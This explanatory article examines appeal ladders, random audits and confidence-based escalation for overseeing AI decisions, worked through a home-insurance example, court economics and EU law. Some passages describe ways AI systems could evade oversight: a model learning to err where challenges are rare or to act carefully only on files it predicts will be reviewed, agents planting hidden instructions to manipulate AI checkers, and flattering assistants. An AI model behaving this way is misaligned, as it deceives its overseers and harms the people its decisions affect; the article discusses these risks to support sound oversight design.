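# Appeal and Escalation Ladders for Overseeing AI Decisions

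## What an appeal ladder is and why AI oversight might need one

An appeal ladder is a way to supervise decisions that are too numerous to check one by one. Each decision stands unless somebody challenges it. A challenge brings in a reviewer who costs more than the original decision maker and ought to be more reliable. The loser can often appeal to an even more expensive reviewer, and so on until the dispute reaches a last reviewer whose ruling is final. Courts have long worked in roughly this way. Interest in ladders for AI systems is more recent, and arose because these systems now produce decisions, computer code and other work faster than people can read it.

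### The path of one insurance claim

Insurers already use software for much of their claims work. An executive at Lemonade, a New York insurer, told Claims Journal that 55% of its claims are automated (*Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception*, 2025). Suppose another insurer lets an AI system decide every home claim and adds an appeal ladder.

A homeowner claims $2,400 for a kitchen floor ruined by water. An AI system processes the form, the photographs and the policy, classifies the leak as slow, and denies the claim because the policy covers only sudden leaks. The AI system is the decision maker, and its denial is level zero of the ladder. The homeowner has 30 days, called the challenge window, to dispute the denial. If the homeowner doesn't challenge it in that time, the denial becomes final without a reviewer seeing the file.

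This homeowner has a plumber's report of a burst pipe, and so becomes a challenger on the ninth day. The challenge requires a $50 bond, which the insurer returns if the denial is overturned and keeps if it is upheld. Winning is worth $2,400 and losing costs $50. Leaving aside the homeowner's time and any further appeals, a challenge is financially worthwhile for anyone whose chance of winning exceeds the break-even probability of 50 / (50 + 2,400), or about 2%, so the bond deters only people with almost no case.

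Level one is a stronger AI model that is too expensive to run on every claim. It reviews the file again with the plumber's report added, finds old staining in the photographs, and upholds the denial. The homeowner posts a second bond, this one for $200, and appeals to level two, a human claims adjuster. The adjuster phones the plumber, learns that the stains date from an earlier repair, and reverses the denial. The insurer, now the losing side, posts its own bond and takes the case to the final reviewer, a panel of three senior adjusters from outside the company. They side with the homeowner. The insurer pays the $2,400, returns the homeowner's two bonds, and forfeits its own.

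The ladder is attractive to the insurer because most files never reach the adjuster. If homeowners challenge one denial in fifty, and take one in five of those challenges to the adjuster, then 10,000 denials produce 40 files for the adjuster to review. If the adjuster reverses 12 of them, the overturn rate at that level is 30%. But that rate covers only contested cases, and the 9,800 unchallenged denials may have been wrong more or less often. To find out, the insurer would need a random audit, which is a review of randomly selected decisions, whether or not anyone complained.

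An appeal ladder also works only on errors that someone can both recognise and gain from exposing. In the example, if the AI system wrongly pays an inflated claim, the homeowner knows about the mistake but has every reason to keep quiet, while the insurer has a reason to object but may not know about it.

### Why review is scarce

An appeal ladder is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too hard for the overseer to check unaided. The argument for using one is that there is too little review. The best recent figures on this shortage come from software development, where AI agents (systems that take actions such as running commands or editing files) do the most work.

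Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports that its staff and agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day into its main repository in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure, and a company cannot increase its number of experienced reviewers sevenfold in one summer.

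When a person must approve each of an AI's actions, attention becomes the limit well before the number of available people does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the percentage alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one ordinary prompt partway through each coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

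Anthropic was comparing a feature it wanted to ship with the habit the feature would replace. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, so people guarding their own files might do better. It is harder to attribute the decline within sessions to the low stakes, since they were the same at the start as at the end.

The same document reports that users reject 39% of plans when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, which is more encouraging for putting people near the top of a ladder. People apparently do exercise judgment when a question is large enough and does not arrive every few seconds. A human reviewer at level two of the insurance ladder works under these conditions, with few files and a written objection in each. But the classifier's 89% weakens the case for ladders. Where an inexpensive automatic check performs that well,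 running it on every decision may work better than waiting for complaints, and a ladder would then be useful only for disputes the check cannot settle.

As users gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to move towards supervising by exception without being told to. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. They approve less in advance and step in more often when something looks wrong, which is an informal version of letting a decision stand unless someone challenges it.

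That study also covered nearly a million individual actions by agents that outside customers had built on Claude. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Reversibility matters for appeal ladders because a reviewer who rules three weeks later can still order an insurer to pay but cannot unsend an email. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and almost half were software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo. The irreversible share could be a good deal higher in medicine or finance.

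Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the skills overseers need, and that the current design of agents makes this worse. If they are right, the adjuster at level two slowly loses the ability to judge claims once the AI system handles all the ordinary ones, and adding reviewers would not solve the problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of many agents working together. A ladder could fail this way if challenges arrive in bulk, which is easy to arrange when AI systems can write them.

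### Courts, blockchains and debate

The basic argument for an appeal ladder comes from the economics of appeal courts. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should pay for a second tribunal instead of better trials. He answered that litigants know things about the errors in their own cases, and the right to appeal puts that knowledge to use. The higher tribunal then hears only a fraction of cases, which keeps the cost low. This also explains why the losing party, rather than the higher court, starts the appeal, since the court would have to search for errors that the litigant already knows about. The argument depends on the loser having some idea of whether the decision was wrong. A homeowner with a plumber's report does, but someone turned down by an opaque credit model may not.

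Appeal ladders borrow their bonds and deadlines from blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record, most often of payments and ownership, of which many independent computers keep matching copies. Each computer repeats every calculation before accepting it, so calculating on a blockchain is slow and expensive. In an optimistic rollup, an operator instead processes a large batch of transactions on its own machines and posts a compressed record and the result to the blockchain. The rollup is called optimistic because the result is presumed right unless someone disputes it within a challenge window, commonly about a week. In many designs, the two sides of a dispute then use bisection, repeatedly halving their disagreement until one small step remains that the blockchain can run itself, and the side in the wrong loses its bond. This final review is practically infallible because arithmetic has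 a right answer that a machine can compute. Calculation can't settle whether a leak was sudden, so a design that borrows a rollup's bonds does not gain its certainty.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed AI debate in 2018 to address the problem of a reviewer who understands less than the parties. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who can be a person or a model weaker than either of them. The researchers hoped that a judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument could still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. In a ladder, debate is one way to run the hearing at any level. It does not determine which decisions deserve a hearing. Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, has separately suggested using wagers for that problem.

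### How much is proposal and how much is in use

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, combines several of these pieces in a scheme for a market where people and AI agents hire other agents. An agent that takes on a task first puts a financial stake in escrow. The stake is held by a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out money when set conditions are met, so neither side can touch it. Once the agent has done the work, the contract treats it as successful unless the client formally challenges the result within a fixed dispute period by posting a matching bond. If an automatic procedure cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the contract releases or confiscates the stake accordingly. An error discovered after the dispute period still lowers the agent's public reputation score.

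This scheme differs from the insurance example in ways that matter to a designer. The decision maker has money at risk from the start, whereas the insurer posted a bond only when it appealed. Only the client may bring a challenge, so harm to an outsider doesn't trigger one. Tomašev and colleagues describe no appeal beyond the single panel stage, so the ladder is very short. They present the scheme as a proposed framework and report no trial of it. Their account of the dispute procedure doesn't specify the size of the stake or the length of the period.

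Tomašev and colleagues want to keep human involvement rare because overseers who receive too many requests end up approving them by habit, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This fits the decline Anthropic measured in its testers. They also concede two weaknesses. An agent may plant hidden instructions in its work to manipulate the AI systems that check it, a danger that no appeal court has had to plan for. Strong verification also costs money, so poorer users may have to accept unverified or optimistic execution and carry more of the risk. To address this, they want a guaranteed minimum of reliability for everyone. Bonds raise the same concern, since $200 is a larger sum for some homeowners than for others.

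Some parts of an appeal ladder are much more developed than others. Appeal courts are old institutions, and optimistic rollups secure real money every day. Tiered review of AI output is also in regular use, though without challengers or bonds. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides, based on risk, whether each code change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Some parts of the code always require a person. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The team also uses several other layers of automated checking, so we can't attribute these results to the tiers alone. Claude Code's automatic mode also has a small escalation rule. After its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking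 the user for approval.

In both of these systems, a rule written in advance determines when a person reviews a decision, so nobody has to complain. The full combination is still mostly a proposal. In it, an AI system's decision stands unless a challenger stakes something against it, and each further challenge goes to a more expensive reviewer. GenLayer, a blockchain project that uses language models as validators and includes bonded appeals in its design, comes closest.

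### Correcting errors and preventing them

An appeal ladder can correct individual errors, as when the adjuster reversed the denial. It can also cause the decision maker to make fewer errors. A designer needs to know which of these purposes a given feature is meant to serve.

Suppose that 500 of the insurer's 10,000 denials are wrong, that homeowners challenge 150 of those, and that the ladder reverses 120. Correction has helped 120 people, and 380 wrong denials still stand. Now suppose the insurer studies the reversals, finds that its AI system misreads old water stains, and retrains it, so that the next 10,000 denials contain 300 errors. Prevention has spared 200 people a wrong denial, including many who would never have challenged it. Prevention is the only way a ladder helps people who lack the time, the confidence or the $50 to file a challenge.

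Shavell's main argument is about correcting errors, although he also discusses lawmaking, in which a higher court's rulings guide later cases. The bond in the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues is meant mainly to prevent errors by making careful work the profitable choice. How this incentive would affect an AI system is less clear than how it affects people. A trial judge may dislike being reversed, and a company dislikes losing money, but a language model has no savings to protect. Losing a bond changes its behaviour only if the operator who paid the bond repairs or replaces the model, training uses the rulings as feedback, or the operator writes the lesson of a ruling into the model's instructions.

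Training a model on reversals can go wrong because the model learns to avoid being reversed, which it can do either by deciding correctly or by making its errors where challenges are rare. If elderly homeowners seldom appeal, wrongly denying their claims produces almost no corrective signal. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models could detect that they were being evaluated. A decision maker that could similarly predict which files will draw a challenge could be careful with those and careless with the rest, and the ladder's records would still show few reversals.

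An appeal ladder that succeeds in preventing errors also becomes worse at correcting them. As the decision maker improves, challengers who search for errors in the hope of a reward find fewer, and they stop once the expected reward no longer justifies the effort. New errors then go unnoticed. Economists and blockchain designers call this the verifier's dilemma, and it threatens a ladder most when the AI system it oversees is nearly always right.

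## Choosing between challenges, random audits and escalation on low confidence

The verifier's dilemma arises because an appeal ladder relies on outsiders to start each review. The operator can also start reviews by picking decisions at random, or the AI system can escalate a case when its confidence is low. Each method finds errors that the others miss, and the choice depends mostly on who knows about an error and what that person would do about it.

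### Complaints and patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the United States Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress investigates agencies on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives people harmed by an agency a way to complain, then follows up their complaints. Fire alarms are less work for Congress because the complainants do the searching, so a Congress that seldom starts investigations may still be doing its job.

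Shavell's 1995 argument for appeals also relies on what losing parties already know. It assumes that appeal judges look only at what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption, and Shavell defended it in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). The assumption matters for AI reviewers because, if most people who appeal have good cases, a model trained on past appeals could learn to reverse nearly every decision without weighing the file, which would soon attract people with bad cases.

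### How the threat of an appeal changes the first decision

In 1995 Shavell focused mainly on correcting errors after they happen. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), he instead asked how the possibility of an appeal affects the first decision maker.

In the basic model, a decision is a number, such as the amount an insurer must pay. The correct amount is d, but the decision maker would rather choose a different amount, x, perhaps because of a private interest. One party wants the highest possible amount and the other wants the lowest. Either can appeal at a cost of c, and the appeal court always sets the amount to d. Everyone involved knows d and c.

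A party who appeals gains the difference between the first decision and d, so an appeal is worthwhile only if that difference exceeds c. This means nobody appeals an amount between d − c and d + c. Any amount outside this range provokes an appeal, which ends in d. The decision maker does better by choosing an amount inside the range that is closer to x than d is. The best choice is x if it lies inside the range, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to x. Nobody then appeals, so the threat of appeal improves decisions without anyone paying for a hearing.

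Shavell includes a penalty for being reversed, but its size makes no difference in this basic model, because even without a penalty the decision maker avoids an appeal that would take away the preferred outcome. The penalty begins to matter when the decision maker cannot predict who will appeal, for example because appealing costs some parties more than others. The decision then falls somewhere between x and d, some parties appeal, and a heavier penalty moves the decision closer to d. These appeals use up resources and can cost society more than they are worth, because each party considers only its own costs and gains.

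Several of Shavell's extensions are relevant to AI reviewers. If the parties and the decision maker can't predict the appeal court's ruling, the decision maker aims for the average ruling they expect, which may be further from the correct one than the decision maker's own preference. An erratic reviewer can therefore make first decisions worse. Appeals are worthless if the reviewer and the decision maker have the same preferences, which is a reason not to have a model review a copy of itself. The threat of appeal also weakens if only one side can appeal, and with several levels of appeal it depends on the preferences at the highest level.

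### Random audits in the same model

Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring, which works like a random audit. An authority checks each decision with probability p, and each check costs m. If the decision differs from d, the authority changes it to d and imposes a sanction k. A decision maker who chooses x keeps that outcome with probability 1 − p, and otherwise ends up with d and the sanction. Choosing x does not pay if

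(1 − p) × G < p × k,

where G is how much more the decision maker values x than d.

When this condition holds, the decision maker chooses exactly d. Appeals usually can't achieve that, because they leave errors smaller than c uncorrected. But the authority has to keep paying an average of p × m per decision even when every decision is correct, because the deterrent disappears if the checks stop. The threat of an appeal costs nothing in the basic model, because the parties have already seen the decision and appeal only if it is bad.

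Suppose the correct payment on every claim is $2,400, but training has left an insurer's AI system with a preference for paying $1,500. The system treats each dollar above $1,500 as a loss of one dollar, so G is 900. Each dollar of error does one dollar of harm. An appeal costs each side $200, and an audit costs $300.

If the system anticipates appeals, it pays $2,200, the lowest amount that nobody will dispute. The insurer can make it pay $2,400 by auditing just over 10% of claims if the sanction is equivalent to $8,100, but would have to audit just over 75% if the sanction were only $300.

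| Arrangement | Review cost per claim | Average error left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System anticipates appeals that cost $200 | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| System anticipates appeals that cost $20 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Audits of 10%, sanction of $8,100 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Audits of 75%, sanction of $300 | $225 | $0 | $225 |
| Audits of 10%, no sanction | $30 | $810 | $840 |
| System ignores appeals, every claimant appeals | $400 | $0 | $400 |
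| System ignores appeals, one claimant in ten appeals | $40 | $810 | $850 |

Audits do better than $200 appeals if the sanction is heavy and worse if it is light, and $20 appeals do better than both. Shavell also concludes that either audits or appeals can be better. Costs are highest when the system doesn't respond to the threat of review at all, which may well be true of an AI system.

### What replaces the fear of reversal

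Shavell's decision maker prefers a particular outcome and can foresee an appeal, but an AI system that denies claims may do neither. Many of its errors are unintentional, and the threat of an appeal prevents such errors only if it leads someone to take more care. The operator could do this by paying for a longer analysis of difficult files.

Penalising a model in training for each reversed decision is the closest substitute for a judge's fear of reversal, but the model may learn to err where people rarely complain. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) describes a similar danger in a formal model of trial judges who have no personal bias but dislike being reversed. If they dislike it enough, their judgments favour the party with more resources. The right to appeal can also lead unbiased judges to put less effort into getting cases right. An operator can reduce the bias towards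 parties with more resources by training on randomly audited decisions as well as challenged ones, since the training signal then depends less on who has the means to complain.

The threat of replacement is another possible incentive. A company whose model loses too many appeals may lose the contract, so it has a reason to build a better model. This incentive acts on the company, doesn't automatically reach the model, and works only as fast as the company can release new versions. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make a similar point about legal liability: giving an AI agent obligations would not in itself give it a reason to care about breaking them.

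If the operator neither trains on the rulings nor replaces the model, reviews can only correct individual errors. Challenges can still be much more efficient than audits when errors are rare. In the earlier example, the insurer's ladder corrected 120 of the 500 errors among 10,000 denials. If homeowners brought 200 challenges, including some against correct denials, those corrections took 200 reviews. The same reviewer would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen files to find as many errors. But audits also reach wrong denials that nobody challenged, which a ladder that relies on complaints would miss however skilled the reviewer was.

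### Escalation when the model is unsure

The decision maker can also start a review itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule for a simple case in which a human review always costs the same amount and a wrong decision costs more. The model should escalate when its probability of being right falls below

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If a review costs $30 and an error costs $600, the threshold is 95%. The rule assumes the model is calibrated, meaning it is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. A model whose confidence is ten points too high will in effect use a threshold of 85%.

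DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, now about a generation old, on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They measured each model's caution by telling it how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asking whether it would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still escalated about half the time when it was 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's caution. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one condition and overestimated it by 27 in another.

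Training corrected part of this. After practice on worked examples of the cost calculation, one model made the right choice almost every time, including on a task it had not practised. But the prompt still included how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, its score fell to about 84%, because the training had not taught it to estimate its own accuracy and it made up figures instead.

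Operators can test a confidence threshold against known answers instead of relying on a model's stated confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The researchers started with a high threshold and lowered it step by step, comparing the verdicts above it with human judgments on a calibration set of 500 examples. At each step they calculated a cautious upper limit on the rate of disagreement, and they stopped before that limit exceeded the target. This guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that accepted verdicts will match human judgments at least as often as the target requires. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model, and if its confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

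In one test, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement. Their method met the target in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence reached 90% met the target in only 42% of runs. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that uncalibrated thresholds missed an 85% target in every run on two of its four datasets.

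These guarantees can leave a lot of work for people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested small open models that checked factual answers. An unsure model could search the web and try again, and if it was still unsure, it left the case for human review. The error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of models and datasets. On a set of difficult questions, one of the better models had 86% of its verdicts accepted with a 20% target, but only 2% with a 5% target. Larger models would probably have more verdicts accepted, but where a model is often unsure, a low error rate will always require people to review many cases.

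The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, error rates stayed within the targets even though many of the pages had changed. That is reassuring about ordinary drift, but it doesn't cover claimants who learn what makes the model confident and write their claims accordingly. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that when a judge chooses among several candidates instead of two, higher confidence no longer reliably means closer agreement with people. The paper proposes first narrowing the choice to a shortlist that very probably contains the candidate people prefer.

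An average can also hide poor protection for particular groups. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) looked at the most confident half of a model's answers on a language-understanding test and found an error rate of 8% in English but 29% in Urdu. An insurer using one threshold for every customer would give Urdu speakers worse service and would not see this in its overall error rate.

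Even so, escalation can save money with current models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a service that returns a verdict and its probability without explanation, for about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, Li and colleagues accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On two harder kinds of work, the combination escalated 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy while saving a quarter of the fee. Savings are therefore likely to shrink as cases get harder.

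A system can also escalate when it expects human reviewers to disagree. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how each community moderator would rule on a comment. On a large public dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset built around a real community's rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel. This approach suits judgment calls, where a model could be very confident about a question on which reasonable people differ.

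### Errors made with confidence

Escalation on low confidence can't catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Li and colleagues measured how common such errors are when models compare pairs of answers. Depending on the benchmark, 12–21% of JEV's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6 and 53–68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Escalating only decisions with confidence below 0.9 would therefore miss more than half of Gemini's errors. A larger share does not necessarily mean a larger number of high-confidence errors, because a stronger model may make fewer errors in total.

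*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that detect opinions about named people and organisations. In one collection, 42% of the least confident tenth of predictions were wrong, against 13% of all predictions. Reviewing that tenth would cover more errors than reviewing a random tenth, but still only about a third of the total.

Escalating more decisions may not help if the next reviewer makes the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found 2,332 items on which JEV reported complete confidence. JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them, so sending all 2,332 to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two errors. Both models were wrong on about 2% of the items, though some of these apparent errors were probably mistakes in the benchmark.

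Users can't easily spot confident errors from the output either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined 3,019 confident short answers from a language model that runs on users' own devices. It compared the right and wrong answers on 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and readability, and found only negligible differences. A homeowner reading a denial letter would be in much the same position unless they also had a plumber's report. The best reason to keep challenges when escalation is already in place is that a challenger can bring evidence that neither the model nor a stronger version of it has seen. If the affected person has no such evidence, or benefits from the error, only random audits, of the three methods, are likely to find it.

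### When an agent should ask

An operator may want an agent's actions reviewed before the agent takes them. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a repeated game. At each step, the agent chooses to act alone or ask, and at the same time a human chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the human cannot override an agent that acts alone. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical.

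Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting alone instead of asking, the human is not worse off. The main condition is that a single shared quantity tracks what each player gains by changing its own behaviour. The human also must not benefit just from being asked more often. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. The result then follows almost by definition, because anything that raises one player's reward raises the other's. They also prove that, if safe behaviour is possible, some safe pair of strategies needs the least oversight, and neither player alone can reduce that oversight without giving up safety.

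Their experiments provide evidence that a training signal can teach a model when to defer. They built 144 scenarios from a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and smart locks, then used the shared reward to train two language models, one as the agent and one playing the human. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps.

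Real overseers are unlikely to be so reliable, given how often Anthropic's human testers approved dangerous commands. The scenarios also had risks and penalties marked in advance, so the agent learned to recognise dangers that someone had already identified. An agent with good judgment about when to ask would still miss a danger that neither it nor its trainers had recognised. A ladder gives a second chance in that situation, but only if the damage is reversible.

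### A test for the designer

Shavell ends the 2006 article with conditions for using something like appeals outside the courts. Someone must naturally be in a position to know what the decision maker did or knew, be able to report it credibly, and have a motive to do so, usually because the error hurts them. The designer of an AI system should also ask whether a reviewer can recognise the error, whether anyone can undo the decision, and whether checking every decision would cost too much.

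A denied insurance claim meets all these conditions, but the insurer needs audits to catch overpaid claims because the person who knows about an overpayment has no motive to report it. An agent about to delete the only copy of a database needs a check before it acts, because winning an appeal would not bring the data back. If a reliable automatic check is easy to run, it should come before any ladder. If no available reviewer can recognise the error, none of the three methods will help until the designer finds a better reviewer or makes the question easier to judge.

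Most operators will want to combine these methods. The insurer could send its lowest-confidence denials to a stronger model before the letters go out, accept challenges afterwards, and audit a small random sample throughout.

Some decisions need no ladder because a computer can check them completely in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a system in which an agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action it takes through the system's tools would respect an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In their main example, a travel agency's agent may commit no more than €2,000 and may send a family's passport only to the consulate. The agent cannot break these terms even if it is malicious or a fraudulent email has misled it. The family doesn't have to trust the agent, but it must still trust the proof checker, the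 Airlock's software and the formal description of what each tool does.

The same contract requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and no proof can establish how good a hotel is. Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties agree in advance on a model and prompt, whose rating then counts as the truth. The Airlock can enforce that rating but can't correct it, so the family needs someone to appeal to if the model overrates a bad hotel.

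## Deciding who may challenge

The rules on who may challenge a decision determine which errors a ladder can correct. A hotel will complain if the agreed model rates it too low but keep quiet if the model rates it too high, so an overly high rating comes to light only if the family is also allowed to complain.

Courts often limit appeals to people whom a decision has affected. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, describe such a limit in Australian administrative law and ask whether automated decisions need one too. The answer depends on what each possible challenger knows and stands to gain. For the home insurer, the candidates are:

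| Challenger | What it knows | What it gains | Errors it won't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The homeowner | The facts of one claim | The disputed payment | Overpayments, and errors that the denial letter hides |
| The insurer | The policy and its own records | The money saved | Wrong denials |
| An outsider, such as a consumer group | Whatever is public | A reward, or progress for its cause | Errors in private files |
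| A paid checker | The whole file | A salary or a reward | Errors that cost more to find than they pay |
| Another AI model | The whole file, for every claim | Nothing itself, though its operator may earn a reward | Errors it would also have made |

### One-sided appeals

In Shavell's basic model, either side can appeal, so only errors no larger than the cost of an appeal survive. He then considers the case where only one side can appeal. If that side wants as much money as possible, it never appeals an overpayment, so the error stands, however large. His examples of one-sided appeal include criminal cases, in which ordinarily only the accused can appeal, and claims for Social Security benefits in the United States.

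Suppose again that the correct payment is $2,400 and an appeal costs $200. If only homeowners can appeal, an AI system that would prefer to pay $1,500 raises its payment to $2,200. A system that would prefer to pay $4,000 pays $4,000. Letting the insurer appeal would bring that payment down to $2,600, but only if the insurer knows the claim is inflated.

Training the system on reversals makes the problem worse. The only decisions reversed are underpayments that homeowners challenged, so every correction teaches the system to pay more.

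An assistant that tells users what they want to hear has the same problem. Usually only the user sees the answer, so only the user can challenge it. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound is more likely to dispute deserved criticism than undeserved praise. But unlike a homeowner with an inflated claim, this user is harmed by the error and might complain if the business fails. A long challenge window would leave time for that complaint, but correcting the error earlier requires either random audits or an opponent, such as a second model instructed to look for flattery.

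### Why people who could appeal don't

Many people don't appeal even when a decision has hurt them. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a platform's decision about their content and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 didn't know how, and others expected no response. That expectation was reasonable, since people who did appeal complained of missing instructions, unanswered requests and no access to a human. The survey is several years old, and a removed post usually matters less than a denied insurance claim, so the reasons people gave are probably a better guide than the proportions.

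*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that cost, time and ignorance of legal rights also stop people from challenging decisions when a court is the only remedy. It cites reports that American state governments using automated decisions failed to tell people that a decision existed, explain it adequately or say how to appeal. Shavell's argument for appeals does not hold for people in that position.

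A case from Houston shows how much effort it can take to challenge a decision without an explanation. The school district used a statistical system to rate teachers and dismissed some of them partly because of their scores. The company behind the system kept its method secret. Twelve teachers and their union had to go to court to establish that they couldn't meaningfully challenge a score without knowing how the system produced it.

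People want the right to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. They randomly varied each system's error rate, who made the decision and what safeguards applicants had. Offering human review after a rejection raised the probability that a participant chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. This effect stayed almost the same as the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%, though it should have grown if participants valued appeals only for correcting errors.

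People may value a right to appeal partly as a sign of respect. Participants may also have assumed that the review worked equally well everywhere, since the descriptions gave no information about its quality. Either way, an operator can't infer from customers' approval of an appeal process that it corrects many errors.

Some of these obstacles are inexpensive to remove. The insurer could put its reasons and a button to challenge the decision in the denial letter, promise a reply by a certain date, and let a relative or a charity file on the homeowner's behalf. Australian practice also includes warning people before an adverse decision and letting them respond, which would have brought out the plumber's report before any denial.

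### What European law guarantees

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has consented to. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance points towards an internal review but does not specify its form.

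Article 12(5) of the GDPR also requires organisations to handle requests under Article 22 free of charge, unless they can prove that a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". An insurer that keeps the bond of everyone who loses is charging many people whose requests were reasonable, even if a refundable bond is arguably not a fee. The insurance ladder described earlier would be hard to defend in the EU, because a homeowner must risk $50 and then $200 before a human looks at the file. A safer design would make the first challenge and access to a human free, and reserve bonds for professional challengers and for appeals beyond what Article 22 requires.

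The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among member states seemed to drop the changes to Article 22, which it welcomed. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), published that day. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing article remains in force until the two sides agree.

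The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which helps a challenger but is not a right to appeal. Article 86, which Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces, applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III. A person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The annex covers areas such as hiring and education. Its insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so the annex probably doesn't cover a denied home insurance claim.

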